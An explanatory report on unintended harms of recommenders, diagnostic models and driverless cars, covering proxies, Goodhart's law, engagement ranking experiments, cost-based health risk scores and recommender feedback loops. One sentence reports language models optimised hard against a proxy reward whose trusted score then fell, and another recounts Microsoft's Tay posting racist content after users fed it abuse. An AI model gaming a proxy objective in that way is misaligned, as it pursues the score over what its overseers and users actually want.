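# Unintended consequences of carefully designed algorithms: recommendation, diagnosis and driving

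## What an unintended consequence is, and how these systems decide

Algorithms now pick much of the music people hear, flag patients who may be ill, and drive taxis with nobody at the wheel. An unintended consequence of such a system is an effect that its designers did not aim for. It can do harm even when the designers took care and the software runs exactly as they wrote it. A music service can rank a good song so low that nobody hears it, depriving its writer of some income and listeners of a song they would have loved. A diagnostic model can score a scan as normal when the patient has a tumour, and the patient may lose months of treatment. A driverless car can pull forward when it should have waited for a pedestrian, and can injure that person within a second or two, before anyone could have reviewed its decision.

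Pew Research Center defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for solving a problem or completing a task, which would include a recipe. In most of the systems this report covers, engineers write only some of the instructions by hand, including a training procedure that fits a model to stored examples by adjusting its internal numbers. The procedure needs an objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as the share of songs that listeners play to the end or the number of scans on which the model and a radiologist disagree. Often nobody can measure what matters, so the designers use a measurable substitute, called a proxy, such as clicks for satisfaction or a hospital billing code for a disease.

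Once a model is in use, the cases it handles may differ from the data engineers used to build it. This is called distribution shift, and switching from one hospital's scanners to another's can be enough to cause it. The model's outputs may also shape the data it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. Sign-off is a human's approval of a particular decision before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist gives sign-off by reading each scan before the report goes out, but a manager's review of last month's error rates is not sign-off. Whether a system may act without sign-off depends largely on how bad its errors are and whether anyone can undo them.

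### Four causes of harm

In a malfunction, the system does not work as designed, for example because a sensor fails or a programming error swaps two patients' records. In misuse, someone uses a working system for a purpose its designers did not want, as when a promoter buys fake plays to push a song up the rankings.

An accepted trade-off is a harm that the designers foresaw, weighed and decided to allow. Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk of a disease is 10% or more. Among 100 patients whom the model scores at 8%, about eight have the disease if the scores are accurate, and the hospital misses them all. These missed cases are called false negatives. The hospital chose 10% knowing that a lower threshold would catch them but would also produce more false alarms, called false positives, and send more healthy people for biopsies.

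That leaves harm from a system which does what its designers built it to do, where they neither wanted the harm nor reckoned with it. This is the unintended consequence in the strict sense. (Car engineers treat it as a category of its own, with a separate safety standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken.)

*Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research* (Benbya, Strich and Trieu, 2025), a review of work on information systems, includes Australia's "Robodebt" programme among its algorithmic cases. The government wanted to streamline the recovery of overpaid welfare, but the programme caused severe psychological distress. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then spent six months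 on benefits with no income. The software would assign them an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight on benefits, so they would appear to owe money back. The arithmetic was correct, but the average was a bad proxy for fortnightly income, especially for people with irregular work, who are also likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

### Why the borders blur

Anyone who knew how casual workers earn their living could have foreseen the Robodebt problem, so "unintended" is an awkward word for it. Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue more generally, in *Unintended by Design*, that the phrase "unintended consequences" has come to cover harms that designers could anticipate but regard as someone else's responsibility. They illustrate this with a composite of several conversations they had, in which a smart-city enthusiast praises central traffic control because it clears a path for ambulances.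 A colleague answers that it also permits mass surveillance, that one hack could stop a whole city, and that a faster ambulance does little for a patient who then waits for hours at the hospital. The enthusiast replies that there are always unintended consequences, even though the colleague has just predicted them.

Parvin and Pollock draw on the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who traced how "unintended" displaced the older word "unanticipated". The change erased a useful distinction, since people can anticipate an effect without intending it. When the two words mean the same thing, people who did not want a harm also seem not to have expected it, so they avoid having to explain why they went ahead.

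The criticism is fair, but foreseeability is also hard to judge. After a crash almost any cause looks obvious, and a design team can list hundreds of imaginable harms without learning which of them will happen. It is probably more useful to ask what the team could have found out before release, how much effort that would have taken, and whether the team looked. Teams often have little reason to look. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that not every design process includes an impact assessment, that buyers may ignore effects on third parties, and that courts and legislators tend to wait for evidence of harm. Foreseeable harm that nobody foresaw is therefore an unintended consequence, while harm that designers foresaw and ignored is closer to an accepted trade-off, except that nobody weighed it against the benefits.

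Benbya and colleagues recommend asking "unintended by whom" and "for whom", because one group may have planned a consequence that surprises another. For example, the engineers may not have intended a ranking to favour famous songs, but this may suit the largest record companies and hurt a new band. Unintended consequences can also be good. Benbya and colleagues cite a case in which sending prescriptions electronically gave pharmacists more responsibility and professional influence.

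Unintended consequences are also hard to separate from misuse and malfunction. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from what Twitter users wrote to it, and within hours, as Pew Research Center recounts, it was producing racist and Holocaust-denying posts. Users misused Tay by sending it abuse, but Microsoft had designed it to learn from them. Malfunction is hard to define for any trained model, because there is no line-by-line specification to check its behavior against, and even a model that misreads a scan has applied the numbers fitted in training exactly.

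### Merton's account, applied to algorithms

The standard analysis comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Strictly speaking, Merton wrote, the consequences of an action are only "those elements which would not have occurred had the action not taken place", so every claim of harm is a comparison. For example, anyone who claims that driverless taxis cause injuries must compare those injuries with the ones human drivers would have caused on the same trips. Merton added, as Parvin and Pollock stress, that actual results come from both the action and the conditions around it. In a hospital, those conditions include the waiting room.

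Merton then asked why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. One reason is ignorance, either because the situation has too many variables or because nobody knows which facts to collect. The same applies to algorithms. A music service has records of what listeners played and skipped, but not of what they would have enjoyed if the service had shown it to them, and more records of plays and skips will not fill that gap.

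Error is another source of unintended consequences. Merton's description of it includes the assumption that an action that worked before will work in a new situation, a problem known in machine learning as distribution shift. Algorithms may be more prone to it than people are. A doctor can notice that a case is unusual and call a colleague, but a model without a special check applies the same fitted rule and returns a number that looks like any other.

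Merton's most quoted phrase, "the imperious immediacy of interest", describes people so intent on the immediate result that they don't consider further results. A reminder may correct this lapse in a person, but an optimised system gives zero weight to whatever its objective omits, however much the designers care about it. The interest in the immediate result still belongs to the people who chose the objective.

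Basic values, which Parvin and Pollock put in the same category, apply less well to software. Merton meant people who do what their values demand regardless of the consequences. Software has no values in that sense, but its makers do, and those convinced that automation is progress may be less inclined to look for its drawbacks.

Finally, Merton observed that a prediction can change what happens by becoming part of the situation. He was thinking of public predictions about society, but an algorithm's prediction can have the same effect without being public, as long as someone acts on it. If a bank refuses a loan because a model predicts default, the refusal may cause the applicant to miss a payment elsewhere, and the record of that missed payment then seems to confirm the prediction.

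This scheme doesn't really account for errors being copied. An official's misjudgement affects only the cases that official handles, but a model's affects every hospital or car that runs the same version.

### From data to action and back

A recommender uses people's past choices and facts about items to rank the items and decide which ones a user sees. Some recommenders predict a person's choices from those of people with similar histories, some look for items that resemble the person's earlier choices, and many combine the two. A diagnostic model takes an image, test results or a medical record and produces a number, usually the probability of a disease. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a driver, within set conditions. It uses readings from sensors such as cameras and radar to control steering, braking and acceleration.

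Different as these are, they run through the same chain.

| Link | Recommender | Diagnostic model | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Plays, skips, searches | Past scans with doctors' diagnoses | Recorded drives, live sensor readings |
| Prediction | Chance that this listener plays this song | Chance that this patient has the disease | Where each road user will be in a few seconds |
| Decision rule | Show the songs with the highest scores | Flag any score above a threshold | Take the path with the lowest expected cost |
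| Action | A list appears on the screen | An alert reaches a doctor | The car moves or waits |
| Effect on the world | Some songs gain an audience | Treatment starts early, late or never | People nearby react; the trip ends safely or not |
| New data | Plays of the songs on the list | Results for the patients whom doctors tested | Logs of the drive |

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) lays out much the same sequence and describes it as naturally cyclic, because decisions based on a model affect the world that the next data come from. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call it "the machine learning loop". The sequence is useful because different mechanisms of harm start at different steps, and a remedy at one step may do nothing for a problem at another.

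Proxies enter with the data, when someone chooses which recorded quantity will count as the right answer, and training carries that choice into every prediction. Shortcuts arise during training, when a model learns to rely on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The model can score very well until distribution shift removes the mark. Road situations that no engineer specified also cause trouble at prediction, because the car has to forecast the behaviour of something unlike anything in its data.

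At the decision rule, components that work well on their own can interfere with each other. For example, one driving feature may delay or suppress another that would have prevented a crash. The decision rule also determines whether a recommender explores, which means deliberately showing items it is uncertain about to learn about them. In some systems, a person must sign off on the decision before the system acts. The main weakness of sign-off is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer over their own evidence. When the system acts, a whole fleet can make the same mistake in many places because its vehicles run copies of the same software.

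Developers usually test a model's predictions, but the harm or benefit comes later, in their effect on the world. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". For example, a model that ranks patients by risk almost perfectly may help none of them if the clinic has no free appointments.

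A feedback loop forms when a system's decisions affect the data it later learns from. If a music service never shows a song, the song gets no plays there, and the next round of training may treat the lack of plays as a sign of low appeal. This can increase popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to show already popular items more than tastes or quality warrant. In medicine, the distortion can run in the opposite direction. If an alert helps save a patient, the record shows that the patient survived, which can make the alert look like a false alarm.

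### What Level 2 and Level 4 mean

In a car, the human's role in this chain depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system continuously steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) tells drivers: "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 4, the system does all the driving, but only within limits such as a particular service area. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes this level as "System drives, you ride".

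The term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of the standard, distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by how the system responds when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system can call on a human to take over, but a Level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself, even after a complete loss of power.

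A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. It also describes the role that the design assigns to the human, so someone who stops watching the road while cruise control runs is still the driver under SAE International's definitions. A level does not measure skill, and a Level 4 taxi could drive worse than a Level 2 car on the same street. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes for a moment rather than taking over part of the driving for a sustained period.

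According to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention. Level 4 systems operate in taxi fleets such as Waymo's, which *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses as the example of that level. Carmakers' labels make this distinction less clear. *Hyundai autonomous driving* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that Hyundai is launching Level 4 robotaxis in the United States, while its "Level 2++" personal cars will not arrive until 2028. The SAE scale has no "Level 2++", and drivers of these cars have the same responsibilities as drivers of any Level 2 car.

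Supervision at Level 2 is weaker than sign-off because the car has already begun to steer by the time the driver can object. Nobody aboard a Level 4 taxi is responsible for supervising it. The car can request remote assistance (advice from a person elsewhere), but only if its software detects a problem.

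## Optimising a measurable stand-in for the real goal

Designers use proxies largely because the data already exist. A music service logs every play and skip, and a hospital's billing department knows what each patient cost last year. Careful designers first check that the proxy tracks the quantity they want, but an optimised system picks out extreme cases, and the check mostly covers ordinary ones.

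### Why errors collect at the top of a ranking

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making systems, lists several mechanisms behind this effect, known as Goodhart's law.

The simplest one needs only a proxy that equals the true value plus some random error. Suppose a music service gives each song a score, which is the listener's real enjoyment plus an error unrelated to it. A song needs a high total to reach the top of the list, and a lucky error helps it as much as real appeal does. The top songs are therefore better than the rest on average, but worse than their scores suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the size of the gap. If the errors average out to zero, then

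*expected true value = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E)*

where V is the variance of the true values (how widely the songs really differ) and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are equal, a song that scores 4 points above average is really only about 2 points better than average, and error supplies the other 2. The proxy would still look respectable in a check beforehand. By a formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), its correlation with the true value would be about 0.71.

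In this model, optimising harder still helps because a higher score always means higher expected enjoyment, although the gain is smaller than hoped. The results are worse when very large errors are more common than very large true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the result "weak" Goodhart if selecting harder on the proxy eventually gains nothing, and "strong" Goodhart if it makes the true outcome worse.

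Suppose a service ranks a million videos by the share of viewers who watch to the end. In a hundred of them, the creator promises a surprise at the end that never comes, so nearly everyone finishes them and feels cheated. These hundred barely affect the correlation between finishing a video and liking it across the million. But if the service shows only the hundred top-scoring videos, all of them may be tricks. *Embedded Agency* describes a partial remedy called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the options instead of the very best. If the service picked from the top 10%, only one pick in a thousand would be a trick. The drawback is that it would show its best honest video no more often than one that barely made the top 10%.

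*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that when researchers optimised language models harder against a proxy score, the more trusted score it stood for rose at first and then fell, a decline that independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy cannot cause.

Proxies can also fail without any random error. Satisfied viewers may leave more comments, but prompting people to comment will not satisfy them. Once video makers learn that a service rewards viewing time, they can pad their videos.

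### Engagement as a proxy for satisfaction

Large social networks rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will like, reply to, share or linger on a post. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten such actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) tested whether users wanted what this ranking showed them, in an audit of 806 US users over two weeks in February 2023.

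A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user and covered the page so that the user would not see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all of the roughly twenty tweets in random order. The questions covered the emotions of the tweet's author, the user's own emotions, any political content and whether the user wanted to see similar tweets. The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations (SD). The SD is a measure of how much ratings varied within the newest-first timeline.

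| Users' rating | Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| "I want tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| "I want tweets like this", political tweets | −0.18 SD |

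Overall, the proxy worked slightly better than no ranking. It failed on political tweets, where users preferred the newest ones to those the algorithm picked. One plausible explanation is that anger introduces a large error into the proxy, because it makes people respond to posts they would rather not have seen.

This fits a more general argument that behaviour can be poor evidence of what people want. Someone who finishes a bowl of crisps on impulse because it was on the table may still wish that the host had put out fruit. Milli and colleagues cite Agan and co-authors, who argue that fast, automatic behaviour carries biases that slower thinking would correct, so an algorithm trained on such behaviour will reproduce them. Earlier studies had trouble testing this, since users might see angry posts simply because they follow angry people. Comparison with the newest-first timeline controls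 for that, and the survey also asked about individual tweets. Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets, time spent and survey answers give opposite results about what users want.

The survey answers are not necessarily the true goal either. People may tell a researcher that they want calm and informative posts because they would like to be the kind of person who wants them. The researchers also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by what each user said they wanted, and the feed became less angry and less hostile. But almost all of this change came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one largely avoided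 this problem, at least within this small pool.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time. The newest-first timeline is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm had helped users find some of the accounts they followed.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

A reaction to one tweet may fade within minutes, so several teams have altered people's feeds for longer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier results. In experiments published in 2023 with Meta's cooperation, researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or demoted sources that shared the user's politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. Gauthier and co-authors (2026) switched users of X (formerly Twitter)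 between its algorithmic and chronological feeds. The results for engagement and political opinions were mixed, and hostility between supporters of the two parties did not change.

Piccardi and co-authors (2025) kept X's algorithm but pushed down posts that seemed likely to polarize. After ten days, this had narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

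Stray and colleagues then ran a larger and longer test around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five new rankings, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Two rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible sources.

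Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between the parties by about 1.5 points. The team compares this with an average US increase of 0.6 points a year, so it would undo about two and a half years of growing hostility. The effect is still very small, at 0.027 standard deviations on the team's overall index. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. With ten main outcomes, one result just under the usual 5% threshold would not be convincing alone, but its agreement with Piccardi's experiment makes it more credible.

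The effect on engagement varied by platform, with people spending 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. This suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising the time people spent there, and that a company need not lose much by making its feed less hostile. However, the rankings designed to reduce hostility also had the side effect of slightly worsening participants' reported experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that received added news or stereotype-challenging posts.

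It seems fairly clear that engagement ranking changes what people see and how they feel as they read it, while its lasting effect on political attitudes is small or absent in experiments of this kind. But these experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people, and the people who write the posts carry on as before. If a platform stopped rewarding anger for everyone, politicians and journalists might write differently, and the effect could be larger.

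### Regulators and courts on addictive feeds

In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, challenged the proxy directly by issuing preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night.

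Findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and a third set, on November 6, dealt with the recommender itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against engagement-based ranking. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They were concerned about repetition, because the feed supplies more of whatever a user watches, and hundreds of dieting videos in a row may be harmful even if a single one is not. The Commission also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

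The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*) and can contest them before a final decision. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would forbid platforms from relying on engagement signals alone when recommending content to children.

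A Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. It awarded $6 million, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). A judge upheld the verdict in June, and both companies have appealed. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. It will also cap children's daily use and stop sending them notifications during school hours, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement cut a trial short, so no court ruled on the states' claims. The states had accused Meta of making its products addictive on purpose, in which case the harm was not an unintended consequence.

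The science behind these cases is in dispute. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts depend on an idea of addiction that experts reject, and that they punish editorial decisions. The verdicts and the null results may conflict less than they appear to. A jury decides whether a product harmed one plaintiff, while an experiment estimates an average effect, which can be close to zero even if a few vulnerable people suffer badly. Stray and colleagues also studied adults at desktop computers, so their null result on well-being is weak evidence about teenagers on phones.

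### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

A proxy used in health care erred in one direction for one group of patients. Many US health systems bought software that scored patients by risk so that they could offer extra help to the neediest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The records included laboratory results that showed how ill each patient was.

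At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the cutoff for automatic selection into the programme, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses. The software predicted the cost of care, as it was designed to, and did not use race as an input. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. This lower spending made Black patients appear healthier than they were.

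Suppose two groups are equally ill, but each unit of illness costs 1 unit of money in group A and only 0.7 in group B. A hospital offers help to anyone predicted to cost at least 8. Members of group A qualify at illness 8, but members of group B qualify only at about 11.4, because 0.7 × 11.4 is roughly 8. Someone in group A with illness 9 therefore gets help, while a sicker person in group B, with illness 10 and a cost of 7, does not.

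The model in this example already predicts cost perfectly, so more data or a more powerful model would not help, and testing it against actual costs would reveal no errors. Lowering the cut-off to 5.6 would admit members of group B at illness 8, but it would also admit members of group A at illness 5.6, so the hospital would need many more places. A better remedy is to change the label, which is the recorded quantity the model is trained to predict. If the model predicts illness instead, a single cut-off treats both groups alike. With a fixed number of places, some of the healthier members of group A would lose theirs.

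Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if Black and White patients at the real hospital had been equally ill at the cut-off, the Black share of those selected for extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the software's developer on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new label reduced this gap by 84%.

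These figures describe one product and use data more than a decade old, so they do not measure the software that hospitals use today. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services requires health-care providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools, but it does not specify which label the tools should be trained to predict.

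Cost was also a plausible choice because every insured patient has a cost record in the same unit, sicker patients generally cost more, and such programmes aim partly to save money. An insurer that wants to forecast its spending should predict cost, but it was a mistake to use the same prediction to decide who needed help.

### Every system needs some proxy

Alternatives to algorithms such as engagement ranking can rely on proxies too. A chronological feed treats recency as a sign of relevance and rewards whoever posts most often. Doctors who choose patients for a programme by hand may notice mainly those who keep their appointments. This is a good argument against abolishing proxies, but it does not justify any particular one. Cost and a count of chronic illnesses are both proxies for need, but Black patients fared much better when the count was used.

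Surveys come closest to measuring the goal itself, at least for recommenders. Their main weakness is that they produce few answers. Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day and answers one question a week has rated about one post in 2,000. Platforms can train a model to predict the missing answers, but it has to infer them from behaviour, so some of the old errors come back. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Milli's re-ranked feed suggests that giving users what they ask for can also make a feed more one-sided.

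Designers can also combine several targets. In the simple model above, averaging ten measurements with independent errors would raise the real share of a high score from a half to about nine tenths. But the errors are often correlated. Twitter combined ten kinds of engagement, and if anger increases replies, shares and lingering, combining them removes little of the error. Combining different kinds of target, such as viewing time and survey answers, helps more. Someone then has to decide how to weigh viewing time against user satisfaction, which is a value judgement with commercial consequences.

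Choosing a better label is probably the strongest remedy when the error disadvantages a known group, as it did in the hospital. This takes expert work, and the data may not exist. The new label can also keep part of the old problem. For example, a count of diagnosed illnesses misses illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, so it may still understate need in a group with poor access to care.

All these remedies work better if designers keep a measure of the real goal out of the objective and use it only for checking. Obermeyer's team could detect the bias because the hospital had blood tests and blood-pressure readings that nobody had trained the software to predict. Collecting such a measure costs money, and once designers start optimising for it, it is no longer an independent check.

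## How recommenders bury good items

A recommender can have a well-chosen objective and still rank items badly, because it mostly gets data on the items it shows. Even a music service that could record exactly how much people enjoy each song they hear could leave an excellent song unheard at the bottom of its ranking.

### From rank to clicks and back

Many recommenders rely on the choices of similar users, a method called collaborative filtering. One common version, matrix factorization, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until multiplying a user's list by an item's list and adding up the results roughly reproduces the recorded choices. Jazz fans and jazz records end up with matching numbers, even though the software has no information about genre. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, explain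 that online shops favour collaborative filtering because it needs no detailed product descriptions.

The drawback is the cold-start problem. A new song has no plays, so training has no data for fitting the song's numbers, and its score reflects little about the song.

Recommenders rank items by score, and people tend to click on whatever is near the top of a list, a tendency called position bias. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this bias with a formula that approximates real click rates, giving an item at rank *n* a weight proportional to *n*^−0.8. The tenth item then has about 16% of the weight of the first, so if two songs are equally good and the service happens to put one first and the other tenth, the first will get about six clicks for every click on the other.

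Those clicks become training data. If the service treats them as a measure of appeal, it will score the first song higher in the next round, and the song will keep its place. The tenth song may drop off the list and then get no clicks.

One correction is to weight the clicks, counting each click on the tenth song as about six. In this example, that makes the two songs equal again. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting could make users better off. But weighting cannot help a song that nobody saw, because it has no clicks to weight.

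Standard tests tend to miss the problem. Developers usually hide part of the recorded behaviour and check how well a model predicts it. But people made those recorded choices from what an earlier recommender showed them. Chaney and colleagues point out that the test therefore favours models that resemble the earlier one. A new model that rightly ranked an unknown song first would get no credit, because nobody in the records had played it.

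### An example with two songs

Suppose 50% of listeners like song A and 60% like song B, and a service plays each song once. There is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that the listener who hears A likes it and the listener who hears B does not.

One play is very little evidence, so the service adds one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike to each song's record. Song A, which was liked on its only play, then has an estimated like rate of 2/3, while song B, which was disliked on its only play, has a rate of 1/3.

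If the service always plays the song with the higher estimate, it plays A. With more plays, A's estimate falls towards its true value of 50%, which is still higher than B's estimate of 1/3. B's estimate doesn't change because nobody hears B. The service will return to B only if A's estimate falls below B's, which has about a 15% chance of ever happening and would take a very bad run, such as four dislikes in a row at the start. In the other 85% of cases, the service plays the worse song permanently, and listeners like about 500 of every 1,000 plays instead of 600. Nothing in the logs would look wrong, since they contain an accurate estimate for A and a dislike for B.

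Exploration can fix this. Suppose the service chooses between the two songs at random for 10% of its next 1,000 plays. B gets about 50 of these plays, and about 30 listeners like it. B's estimated like rate rises to about 58%, so it overtakes A. Fifty plays is still a small sample, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that B would still look worse than A. Once B leads, the service loses about 5 likes per 1,000 plays by sometimes playing A at random, compared with 100 if it never discovers B.

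Exploration is harder with a real catalogue. Giving 50 random plays to each of 100,000 songs takes 5 million plays, and many listeners will hear something they don't want. A service can reduce the number of random plays by exploring only songs that have few plays and show some promise, but then it has to decide what counts as promise before it has much data.

### How much luck decides

It is hard to tell how often good songs fail through bad luck, because a real market has only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories in parallel through an online experiment called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The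 researchers split the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started from zero.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the group without counts. A song could also do well in one world and badly in another, though the audiences were alike. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

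The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, they arranged the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw download counts got a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, which is a very simple recommender. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the second run. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but position bias probably contributed too.

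Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed mathematically how a recommender can lock in early luck. In their model there are two products, white and black. Without recommendations, a customer buys white with probability *p*. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability *r*. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

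*p × (1 − r) + r* if white is ahead, and *p × (1 − r)* if black is ahead.

If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, customers buy white 85% of the time when it leads and 35% when it trails, and its long-run share of sales settles at one of these two levels. Black takes the permanent lead in about 27% of cases, even though customers left to themselves would buy white 70% of the time. With a stronger favourite and a weaker recommender (*p* = 0.9, *r* = 0.25), white always takes the permanent lead, but the recommender still raises its share from 90% to about 93%.

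They then tested more realistic recommenders in a simulation of 50 consumers choosing among 50 products. They measured sales concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales.

| What the simulated shop recommends | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The favourite product of similar customers | 0.81 |
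| The same, with a discount for overall popularity | 0.74 |
| The five best sellers | 0.85 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |

Even with the discount, concentration rose in 83% of the runs. But both kinds of collaborative filtering produced less concentration than a best-seller list, so whether recommenders increase popularity bias depends partly on what they replace.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone

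These results are compatible with what people often say, that recommendations help them discover new things. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, shows how with a small example. Four people each consume a different one of four items, A, B, C and D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but the group consumes only two instead of four, and nobody consumes C or D.

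Lee and Hosanagar studied collaborative filtering in a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, with 82,290 products and about 1.1 million users. It made total sales less diverse than they were without recommendations, though individual customers' purchases sometimes became more diverse. People explored new products, but similar customers explored the same ones. Total sales diversity fell more when the software used purchase data than when it used product views.

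Retraining a recommender can make users' choices more alike. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and measured how much more their choices overlapped than they would have under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When the researchers retrained the recommenders at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, but the items did not suit users correspondingly better. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'.

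Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 customers and simulated two further years with monthly retraining. They varied the share of purchases that customers took from the recommendations. As it rose from 0 to 100%, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly, and their average Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. But collective diversity fell with most algorithms, by up to 28%. With LightGCN, the algorithm that concentrated sales most, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled.

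NeuMF, the most accurate of the algorithms, was the exception. With full adoption, it left collective diversity about the same as without recommendations and reduced the overlap between customers by a third. In this simulation, then, accurate recommendations didn't have to push everyone towards the same items. But the items were whole product categories, such as vitamins, so the simulation can't show what happens to a small brand of vitamins competing with a famous one.

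*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, added listening data from the music service Last.fm. The results depended heavily on the setting. On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm the changes were small, and an algorithm that recommended artists similar to those a listener already played increased both individual and collective diversity.

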